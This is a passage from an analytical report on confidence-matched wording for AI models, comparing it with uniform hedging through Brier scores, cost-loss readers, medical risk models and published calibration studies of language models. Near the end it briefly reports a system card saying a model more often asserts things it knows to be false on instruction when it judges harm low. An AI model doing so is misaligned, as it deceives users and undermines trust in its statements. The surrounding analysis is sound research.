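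The left side is the slope of the straight line that best fits correctness against perceived confidence. A slope of 1 means accuracy rises as fast as confidence, and a slope of 0 means confidence has no linear relationship with accuracy. Matching wins only if accuracy rises by more than half a point for each extra point of confidence. At exactly one half, the wording moves readers' confidence twice as far from overall accuracy as it should, so it ends up as far from the truth as if it had stayed at overall accuracy.

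With two wording levels, the slope is the gap in accuracy divided by the gap in perceived confidence. In the running example, that is 25 points divided by 55, or 0.45. Mean perceived confidence in the example is slightly too high, at 73%, which raises the slope needed for matching to win from 0.50 to 0.51. Firm answers would have to be right about 28 points more often than hedged ones, but the actual gap is 25 points (own calculations).

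The slope depends on the wording as well as the model. If readers took the same firm answers to be 80% likely to be right and the same hedged answers 55%, the slope would be 1 and the Brier score would fall to 0.195, even though the model's signal would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So there is no AUROC below which matching must lose. Even a weak signal is worth conveying if the wording makes suitably small distinctions, which is the idea behind shrinkage.

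Discrimination does determine how much misreading a matched style can survive. For two levels, with w the share of firm answers, the square root of R is

(2 × AUROC − 1) × a(1 − a) ÷ √(w(1 − w)).

If u equals a, matching wins if the typical misreading (the square root of M) is smaller than this. The table keeps the running example's 70% accuracy and its 600 firm and 400 hedged answers, and varies only the discrimination.

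| AUROC | Firm answers right | Hedged answers right | Largest typical misreading at which matching still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 74% | 65% | 4 points |
| 0.60 | 77% | 60% | 9 points |
| 0.64 (running example) | 80% | 55% | 12 points |
| 0.70 | 84% | 49% | 17 points |
| 0.80 | 91% | 39% | 26 points |

*Own calculations.*

The running example, with its 15-point misreading, would need an AUROC of about 0.675 to break even, a small improvement on 0.64. At an AUROC of 0.55, readers would have to understand the wording almost perfectly for matching to break even.

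These figures assume that all readers infer the same probability from the same words. When they don't, the variance of their estimates adds to the Brier score, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.01. If readers disagree just as much about a uniform hedge, the gap between the two styles' scores stays the same. But if they disagree more about phrases such as "I think" than about a standing disclaimer, matching needs a better confidence signal than the table suggests.

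### What matching costs the three readers

The Brier score averages over readers, but matching affects each of the three readers in the running example differently.

The high-stakes reader has a threshold of 0.90. The firm answers seem 95% likely to be right, so this reader acts on all 600 and loses 10 on each of the 120 errors. Checking the 400 hedged answers adds 400, for a total loss of 1,600. The medium-stakes reader makes the same choices but loses only 4 per error, for a total of 880. The low-stakes reader also acts on the firm answers, losing 240, and checks the hedged ones, losing another 400, because they seem only 40% likely to be right, which is below this reader's threshold of 0.50. The total is 640.

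| Reader | Matching | Uniform caution, perceived as 70% | Saved by the information | Lost by the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Medium stakes | 880 | 1,000 | 120 | 0 |
| Low stakes | 640 | 600 | 0 | 40 |

*Own calculations.*

The last two columns assume readers who know how often each wording level is right. Such readers would lose 1,000, 880 and 600. Only the medium-stakes reader would gain from the wording, because information has value only when it changes a decision. The high-stakes reader would still check answers that are right 80% of the time, and the low-stakes reader would go ahead even when answers are right 55% of the time.

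In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove that in every decision problem with a yes-or-no outcome, a reader's average payoff from trusting a forecast equals the payoff from its recalibrated version minus a loss from miscalibration. The recalibrated version replaces each stated probability with the true frequency. The Brier score's split into M and R is one case of this result. So every reader has a break-even condition of the same form, but the sizes of the gain and the loss depend on that reader's threshold.

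This can reverse the Brier score ranking. By that score, matching clearly beats the uniform hedge that readers take to mean 45%. But the three readers together lose 3,120 under matching and 3,000 under that hedge. Matching reduces the low-stakes reader's loss by 360 and the medium-stakes reader's by 120, but increases the high-stakes reader's by 600 (own calculations). If many of a developer's users have a lot at stake, matching could therefore pass the average test and still increase total harm.

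### A condition that protects every reader

Matching harms nobody with a cost-loss choice if, at every wording level, the confidence readers perceive (p) lies between the confidence they take from the uniform hedge (u) and the level's true accuracy (f).

Switching from uniform caution to matching moves a reader's confidence in a group of answers from u to p. This changes what the reader does only if their threshold t lies between the two. If the wording raises confidence, so that u < t < p, the reader stops checking. As long as p is no higher than f, t is below f, so acting without checking is the better choice. If the wording lowers confidence, so that p < t < u, the reader starts checking. As long as p is no lower than f, t is above f, so checking is the better choice. In both cases, the change saves the reader L times the distance between t and f on each affected answer.

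For matching to win, the wording must move readers' confidence toward the truth without overshooting it. This doesn't require calibration. A developer who knows only that the firm answers are right at least 75% of the time can safely word them to seem 75% likely to be right, even if the true figure is 80% or 90%.

In the running example, with u at 70%, the firm answers would have to seem between 70% and 80% likely to be right, and the hedged ones between 55% and 70%. But they seem 95% and 40% likely to be right, so the wording shifts the perceived likelihood in the right direction but too far at both levels. Who gains and who loses then depends on the threshold.

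| Reader's threshold | Change from uniform caution to matching | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | None; acts on everything | None |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Starts checking hedged answers | Harm |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Starts checking hedged answers | Benefit |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Stops checking firm answers | Benefit |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Stops checking firm answers | Harm |
| Above 0.95 | None; checks everything | None |

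*Own calculations.*

Thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95 correspond to cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.20. Richardson's estimate for gritting roads, 0.125, is in the middle of that range, and much of his range for loading fuel onto aircraft also falls within it. His raisin growers, at 0.03, would be safe, because even 95% confidence wouldn't persuade them to stop checking. The people most at risk from overconfident wording are therefore those whose thresholds are fairly high but still low enough for the wording to meet.

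The average condition is easier to meet because it allows some overshoot. At each level, the Brier score favors matching whenever p is closer to f than u is. The firm answers could seem up to 90% likely to be right before they did worse than the uniform hedge on this measure, although readers with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90 would already be worse off. The hedged answers score the same under both styles, because 40% and 70% are both 15 points from 55%, so all of matching's deficit in the running example comes from the firm answers (own calculations).

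For two levels with perceived confidences on either side of u, the stricter condition is both necessary and sufficient. Any overshoot harms readers whose thresholds lie in the overshot range. These readers gain nothing at the other level to offset the harm, because they behave the same way there under either style. With more levels, a reader's gain at one level can outweigh their loss at another.

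### Exaggerated and muted risks in medicine

Medical statisticians have studied nearly the same comparison. A model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome such as cancer, and a doctor treats or tests the patient if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the estimates are bad enough, the doctor would do better to ignore them and treat everyone or no one.

Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated how wrong risk estimates have to be before a model becomes harmful. They measured usefulness by Net Benefit. This is the number of correctly treated patients minus a weighted number of needlessly treated ones, divided by the total number of patients. The weight is the odds at the risk threshold for treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% accepts four needless treatments for each necessary one, so each needless treatment counts as a quarter. A model is harmful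 at a given threshold if its Net Benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

When the treatment is checking an AI answer, the threshold is C/L, and Net Benefit times (L − C) is the reader's average saving compared with acting on everything. A reader who takes a uniform hedge at its true value would choose the better of the two default strategies. For the high-stakes reader in the running example, Net Benefit is 0.222 for checking everything and 0.156 for following the matched wording, so the matched wording is harmful in this sense (own calculations).

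The simulated patients had one predictor, which followed a normal distribution with a higher mean among those who had the event. Van Calster and Vickers varied the difference in means to produce six levels of discrimination, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They combined these with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, simulated 500,000 patients for each combination, and calculated each patient's true risk. Then they distorted the risks in four ways, making them all too high, all too low, too spread out, or too close to the event rate. These distortions don't change the order of the patients, so discrimination stays the same.

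Every distortion reduced Net Benefit, but only some made a model worse than a default strategy. Risks that were squeezed together never did. Risks that were too spread out made it worse at some thresholds on both sides of the event rate, risks that were too high across the board at some thresholds above it, and risks that were too low at some thresholds below it.

The condition for protecting every reader explains this asymmetry. A squeezed estimate lies roughly between the event rate and the patient's true risk, so a doctor who departs from the default because of it is nearly always right. A stretched estimate lies beyond the true risk, so a doctor whose threshold falls between the two wrongly departs from the default. Readers therefore miss chances to improve on the default when differences are muted, but can end up worse off than the default when differences are exaggerated.

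That protection holds only if the muted wording conveys the right level of confidence on average. In the squeezed condition, Van Calster and Vickers kept the estimates right on average. An assistant whose wording varied little but was far too confident would resemble their models with one-sided errors, which did cause harm.

Better discrimination reduced the damage, partly because it moves true risks away from the middle of the scale, so a given distortion pushes fewer of them across a threshold. The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose the firm answers were right 84% of the time and the hedged ones 49%, which raises the AUROC to 0.70, and readers still misjudged both by 15 points. Matching would then have a Brier score of 0.203, beating even a uniform hedge that readers understood well. The high-stakes reader's loss would fall from 1,600 to 1,360, still well above 1,000 (own calculations).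 A moderately better signal can therefore make matching the better style on average and still leave high-stakes readers with large losses.

The damage was also smaller at thresholds close to the event rate. In the running example, this benefits readers whose thresholds are near 0.70. Under uniform caution, their options are almost evenly balanced, so almost any correct hint helps them and a misreading rarely leads them to the wrong choice.

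A model's predictions can become too extreme just because it is used in a new setting. After chemotherapy for a type of metastatic testicular cancer, surgeons commonly remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumor, but the operation doesn't help if the tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict benign tissue from the records of 150 patients at a Norwegian hospital, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The calibration slope on the log-odds scale was 0.53, compared with an ideal of 1, so the predictions were much too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue, and at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than assuming that none did.

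Recalibration removed the harm, but the researchers fitted the correction to the same Indiana patients on whom they tested it, which makes the result look better than it should. Benign tissue was about half as common in Indiana (27% of cases) as in Norway (52%), so the two groups of patients differed considerably. An assistant's users differ at least as much. A developer who tunes the wording on one collection of questions may find it too extreme on another. The running example already has a worse slope than the cancer model, at 0.35 on the log-odds scale (own calculation).

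Models in routine use have had the same problem. Van Calster and Vickers cite a validation of a British version of the Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In that validation, 7% of the women and 9% of the men developed the disease. The score overestimated the risk and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and above.

### Measuring harm to the worst-off reader

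A developer rarely knows users' thresholds, so theorists have looked for measures that cover every user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimizing forecasts for a single score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee good results for all users. Its alternative, U-calibration error, is the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. The measure covers all decision problems with bounded payoffs, because without a bound, raising the stakes could make the loss arbitrarily large.

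U-calibration error is almost exactly the right measure for choosing between the styles. The best constant forecast is the long-run frequency, which is equivalent to a uniform hedge that readers take at its true value. If the error is zero, matching leaves no reader worse off than that hedge would. In the running example, the worst-off cost-loss reader has a threshold just below 0.95 and loses 0.09 × L per answer, because the 600 firm answers are 15 points less reliable than this reader needs (own calculation).

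*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses a more demanding benchmark. Its calibration decision loss is the most any user could gain from recalibrating the forecasts. This measure compares matched wording with a recalibrated version of itself rather than with a uniform hedge, so it is never smaller than the U-calibration error. For cost-loss readers in the running example, both equal 0.09 × L, because the worst-off reader should check everything under either benchmark.

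U-calibration error and calibration decision loss can also be far apart. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who gives a probability of 75% whenever an event is going to happen and 25% whenever it isn't, for an event that happens half the time. Nobody who trusts these forecasts does worse than with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. The calibration decision loss is large, because someone who needs to be 80% sure before acting gets no benefit from the forecasts, even though they always favor the correct outcome. The same would be true of an assistant with an excellent internal confidence signal but overly cautious wording. It would be safe to deploy in place of uniform caution, but its answers would leave out much of the information in that signal.

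U-calibration error and calibration decision loss both use a perfectly calibrated forecast as the benchmark, so neither applies directly when readers misunderstand the uniform hedge. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) introduces a more general measure, the informativeness gap, which allows either forecaster to be miscalibrated. The gap is the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another in any decision problem of a standard size. The two earlier measures are special cases of it. A full comparison needs two gaps, one for each forecaster's largest advantage over the other.

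| Comparison in the running example | Matching's greatest advantage per answer | Uniform caution's greatest advantage per answer |
|---|---|---|
| With uniform caution perceived as 70% | 0.06 × L, at a threshold near 0.70 | 0.09 × L, at a threshold just below 0.95 |
| With uniform caution perceived as 45% | 0.21 × L, at a threshold just above 0.45 | 0.09 × L, at a threshold just below 0.95 |

*Own calculations, for cost-loss readers only.*

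Neither style dominates the other in either row. When readers overreact to the uniform hedge, matching compares much better on average because the hedge does worse. Firm wording still misleads some readers, and a reader with a threshold near 0.95 is no better protected than before.

### The rain example

Feng and colleagues illustrate their argument with forecasts for a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining 1%, this forecaster says 49% or 51%, but it rains on 51% of the days with a 49% forecast and on 49% of the days with a 51% forecast.

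The four-forecast version breaks the rule that perceived confidence must lie between u and f, because 49% isn't between 50% and 51%. Still, Feng and colleagues are right that it serves everyone at least as well as the constant forecast. The swapped forecasts mislead only people with thresholds between 49% and 51%, and these people gain far more from the perfect forecasts on other days than they lose from the swapped ones.

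Feng and colleagues then consider a forecaster who says 99% whenever it is going to rain and 1% whenever it isn't. They mistakenly claim that some users would do worse with these forecasts than with the constant 50%. The 99% forecast lies between 50% and the true 100%, and the 1% forecast lies between 50% and the true 0%, so the condition holds at both levels and no user can do worse. Their general formula for the informativeness gap gives the constant forecast an advantage of zero here (own calculation). The example has the same structure as Hu and Wu's forecaster with 25% and 75%.

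The 1% and 99% forecasts do serve some users less well than perfect ones. A person who would take precautions against even a 0.5% chance of rain takes them every day, including the days that are certain to be dry. But that person would do the same with a constant forecast of 50%. Extreme forecasts can do more harm than the constant one when the true chances are less extreme. If it rained on only 80% of the days with a 99% forecast, anyone with a threshold between 80% and 99% would be worse off.

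### Why expected calibration error can't settle the choice

Developers and researchers most often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If we use perceived confidence instead of stated confidence in the running example, matching has an ECE of 0.15. The uniform hedge has an ECE of 0 if readers take it to mean 70%, and 0.25 if they take it to mean 45%.

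ECE doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always gives the average therefore does as well as one who knows the exact probability in every case. Of the three rain forecasters, the useless one has the best ECE. A developer who chose between styles by ECE alone would prefer a well-understood uniform hedge to any matched style with even a slight flaw, however informative that style was.

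A lower ECE also does not make one matched style safer than another, because ECE does not measure the direction of the errors. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.20, worse than in the running example, which harms two of its three readers. But here both forecasts lie between 50% and the truth, so no user does worse than with a constant 50%, and someone who acts at a threshold of 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration.

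Two variants of the running example have the same ECE and Brier score, but only one harms readers. In a muted version, the firm answers seem 72% likely to be right and the hedged ones 63%. In an exaggerated version, they seem 88% and 47% likely to be right. Every perceived confidence is 8 percentage points off in both versions, so both have an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.2014, which is better than uniform caution's 0.21. The muted version harms nobody, while the exaggerated one harms readers with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.88 or between 0.47 and 0.55 (own calculations).

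ECE limits how much harm matching can do. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a choice between two actions, the loss from trusting the forecasts exceeds the loss from the best possible use of them by at most the ECE. The unit of loss corresponds to L in the cost-loss model. Uniform caution can't beat the best possible use of the wording, so for any reader, matching does at most ECE × L more harm per answer than uniform caution. In the running example, that limit is 0.15 × L, and the worst actual harm is 0.09 × L.

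A low limit on extra loss is less reassuring for people with a lot at stake. If a check costs 3 and a mistake costs 100, as for Richardson's raisin growers, even an ECE of 0.02 allows an extra loss of up to 2 per answer, two thirds of the cost of checking. The limits on calibration decision loss are looser still. Hu and Wu show that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, this loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE, so at an ECE of 0.15 it can range from 0.0225 to 0.30.

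Reducing the ECE can make forecasts less useful. Feng and colleagues had four language models forecast the weather and Bitcoin, then recalibrated the forecasts with six common methods. Several methods lowered the ECE but worsened the informativeness gap in a substantial fraction of cases. This can happen when a correction merges forecasts that ought to stay separate, which improves calibration but reduces resolution.

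ECE is also hard to measure when confidence can take any value. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a forecaster who says 50% for two equally common cases, one of which always happens and one of which never does. The ECE is zero. If the forecaster moves each number slightly towards the truth, the ECE jumps to almost 0.5, even though the forecasts are now more informative. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, but the estimate for the adjusted forecasts then swings between zero and almost 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Rossellini and colleagues instead propose measuring errors over whole ranges of confidence. This measure can be estimated reliably and still limits the harm to people who act whenever confidence is high enough.

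An assistant with two or three wording levels largely avoids this problem on the model's side. In the running example, checking all 1,000 answers would give the accuracy of the firm answers with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the accuracy of the hedged answers with a standard error of 2.5 points (own calculations). Perceived confidence is harder to measure, because a developer has to ask people how likely the answers seem to be right, or observe how people use them, for the uniform hedge and for each level of the matched wording.

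## Whether current models meet the requirement

Confidence-matched wording can help only if a model's internal confidence tracks whether its answers are right and its wording tracks that confidence. Researchers usually measure these two conditions separately. On mixed sets of questions, many recent models do well on the first, but they do much worse on the second.

Where a study reports both accuracy (a) and a Brier score, a model's confidence passes the break-even test if its Brier score is below a(1 − a), the score of a uniform hedge that readers take to mean the model's actual accuracy. The test assumes that readers perceive the model's confidence exactly, so a pass shows only that matched wording could do better on average under that condition. If the confidence fails, it needs recalibrating before it is expressed in words.

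### Stated confidence on a mixed set of questions

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions were divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, requests for particular words from well-known books, and unknowable facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

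| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | Pass |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | Pass |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | Pass |
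| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 | Pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | Tie |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | Fail |

*Constant forecasts and results: own calculations.*

Twelve of the 15 models meet the requirement, including all five versions of GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails badly, even though it is newer than several models that pass. Its stated confidence is nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and it has little relation to whether the answer is right.

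ffrench-Constant and colleagues judge the models more harshly, because they compare them with a score of 0.1875. That is what a model would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time. Five models do worse, among them Claude Opus 4.1. But 0.1875 is the constant forecast for a model that is right a quarter of the time, and Opus 4.1 is right two thirds of the time. A uniform hedge on its answers would score 0.220, so its confidence is still worth conveying.

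When the better models misstate their confidence, they mostly understate it. On the unknowable questions they state about 25% confidence but guess right considerably more often. The researchers prefer this to overconfidence, though readers with low thresholds would still check answers they would be better off using unchecked.

### Harder tasks

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the AUROC and ECE of four models' stated confidence in three sets of tests.

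| Model | First set: AUROC, ECE | Second set: AUROC, ECE | Third set: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851, 0.025 | 0.696, 0.059 | 0.670, 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809, 0.076 | 0.659, 0.222 | 0.748, 0.159 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814, 0.087 | 0.666, 0.256 | 0.712, 0.316 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785, 0.117 | 0.639, 0.314 | 0.617, 0.391 |

The break-even formula gives a rough guide when there is no Brier score, as here. The penalty for miscalibration, M, is at least the square of the ECE. With two equally common wording levels and an accuracy of 50%, the resolution, R, is the square of AUROC − 0.5. So confidence-matched wording can do better than uniform caution only if the ECE is smaller than AUROC − 0.5 (own calculation). All four models meet this condition in the first set. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 meets it in the second, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash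 meet it in the third.

The four models differ far more in calibration than in discrimination. In the second set, their AUROCs are within 0.06 of each other, while their ECEs range from 0.059 to 0.314. Much of the difference between a usable signal and a harmful one is therefore calibration error, which relabelling can correct.

Asking a model how confident it is can also work better than sampling. In the first set, stated confidence separated Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement among ten sampled answers did (AUROC 0.851 against 0.749). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling was slightly better.

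Token probabilities can be an excellent signal when the answer is a single choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model answered 63.7% of them correctly. The researchers corrected its probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant, chosen using 1,000 separate questions, was 4.1, so the original probabilities were much too extreme. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.90 and the ECE was 0.046, which comfortably meets the rough condition.

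### Three signals for the same puzzle moves

The same kind of correction is not always enough. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the pattern. For 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53.4% were right, they compared the raw token probabilities, those probabilities after temperature scaling, and the model's separately stated probability distribution over all the pieces.

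| Signal | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 97% | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Temperature-scaled probabilities | 53% | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Separately stated belief | 55% | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Constant forecast | 53% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.249 |

*Last row: own calculations.*

All three signals fail the requirement. The stated belief misses by only 0.004, which could easily be chance with 554 placements, and its AUROC is almost the same as the running example's. Its ECE implies a miscalibration penalty of at least 0.023, so the information in it must be worth at least 0.019 (own calculation). Perfect recalibration would remove the penalty, and the stated belief would then pass by at least 0.019.

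Poelitz and colleagues also found that stated belief is a poorer guide to errors caused by look-alike pieces than to errors caused by vague instructions. When they made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1 lost about 21 points of accuracy per step and spread its belief over more pieces, as it should. When they added look-alike pieces to the board, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but the spread of belief grew only about a fifth as much. The model often moved its belief from the right piece to a single look-alike, with nearly as much confidence. An AI that matched its wording to this stated belief would express doubt when requests were vague but state many look-alike errors firmly.

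### Chat training and a model's own answers

Training a raw language model on instructions and conversations to make it an assistant tends to worsen its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after such training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The training and the chat format together raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points on average, but increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by about 16 points.

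According to the paper, its Brier scores cover all four answer options, but some of the numbers fit a score calculated on the chosen answer only. In most cases, the choice between these readings doesn't change whether a model beats a constant forecast. Before training, five of the six models beat it under both readings. After training, only Llama 3.1 70B does, while Qwen3 4B and both Gemma 3 models fail under both (own calculations).

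Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then found part of the cause. They asked each model how likely an answer to a question was to be right, presenting the answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

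That last figure is the most relevant to wording, because choosing a phrase is close to what an assistant does when it hedges. A developer can reduce the bias without retraining by asking the model for its confidence in a separate step and presenting the answer as the user's. The experiments covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the bias may be smaller or larger in the leading commercial models.

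### How closely wording follows confidence

To measure the second link, researchers need a number for the wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had a language model split each response into separate claims and rate how decisive the wording of each one was, from 0 to 1. They checked the ratings against people's and found a moderate correlation of about 0.67. For internal confidence, they sampled 20 more responses to the same question and took the share that was consistent with the claim. The faithfulness of a response is then

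1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over its claims.

Suppose 60% of a model's samples support its mackerel answer. Its faithfulness is 0.6 if it writes "two months" without hedging (a decisiveness of 1), and 0.9 if it writes "probably two months" and that wording has a decisiveness of 0.7.

Liu and colleagues scored each model by averaging its faithfulness over all levels of internal confidence, weighted equally, so that a model could not score well just because its confidence was usually high. They tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 on ten sets of questions. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and most wrote decisively whatever their confidence. With the best of four simple instructions for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

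These scores are worse than they look. A model that always writes with full decisiveness gets 0.5 on this measure, while one that words every claim with a decisiveness of exactly 0.5 gets 0.75 (own calculations). Uniform caution at a middling strength would have beaten all 16 models, even though the measure is meant to reward matching and this wording doesn't vary with the model's confidence.

Newer models haven't reached that level either. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version of the measure, on which a model that always gives the same hedge, set at the middle of its confidence range, still scores at least 0.75. Even with a prompt designed to make their wording match their confidence more closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61.

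These models' hedges could still be useful if each model used them consistently in its own way. Readers could learn, for example, that "perhaps" means 80% confidence in one model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model and set, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

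For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on average within the same set of questions and by 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points, but its confidence hardly differed from one phrase to another, so a reader could learn little from them. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. This favors designs with only two or three levels of wording, since current models don't seem to use finer distinctions reliably.

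Numerical confidence ratings are not much better than phrases. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Many models gave almost every answer an 8 or a 10, so the ratings did little to distinguish one answer from another. The stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was worse calibrated than that of base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. Opening the prompt with praise or criticism could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

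### Faithful wording for a wrong confidence

Faithfulness compares an answer's wording with the model's confidence and doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If all 20 samples repeat the same misconception, for instance that smoked mackerel keeps for a year in the freezer, an answer that states it without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

In one task, Zhang and colleagues asked models which edit of a name was humorous. The models' accuracy was relatively low, but their stated confidence followed their internal confidence more closely than on other tasks. The researchers suggest that both kinds of confidence may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

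Improving one link can even weaken the other. For the 16 models in the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between faithfulness and calibration. When they combined instructions to hedge with a method that improves confidence estimates by giving more weight to relevant words, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on questions about obscure facts dropped from 0.57 to 0.13. A developer who improves a model's confidence estimates still has to make sure that its wording matches them.

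### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's confidence can influence what it does even when its wording conveys that confidence poorly. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same SimpleQA questions again, this time with an option not to answer. It declined 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. A 10-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

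The researchers then intervened in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They derived a pattern representing the difference between its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed its confidence down and 7% when they pushed it up. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in the confidence the model assigned to its options. This is good evidence that the model's confidence has a causal effect on whether it declines a question.

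The influence is weak, however, and GPT-4o made little use of the information in its confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69%, only slightly above its original 64%. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those on which its original confidence was highest, about 94% of its answers would have been right (own calculation, assuming that confidence is normally distributed among right and wrong answers).

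In the puzzle, the three GPT models rarely expressed doubt. When they saw the board as an image, they asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. A simple rule would not have fixed this. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging whenever the model's belief was more spread out than usual would have hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. In their experiment with people, hedges chosen by this kind of rule helped much less than hedges aimed at actual errors.

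Newer models may also lean toward answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Its wording now has to flag those extra wrong answers. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. In those cases, the model's wording doesn't match its confidence because an operator asked for it.

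### Training that improves either link

Training can make wording much more faithful. In the metacognitive-feedback study, Liu and colleagues had small open models attach a confidence score to each sentence. They rewarded the models when the scores matched the consistency of their sampled answers, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and format. The new element was that the models also predicted how faithful their own scores were. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, the training gave more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. Another model then turned the scores into ordinary hedges.

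The study also reports accuracy and Brier scores, averaged over ten sets of questions. The Brier scores evaluate internal confidence, so they test the first link, while the faithfulness scores test the second.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.21 | Fail |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 | Pass |
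| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.24 | Fail |
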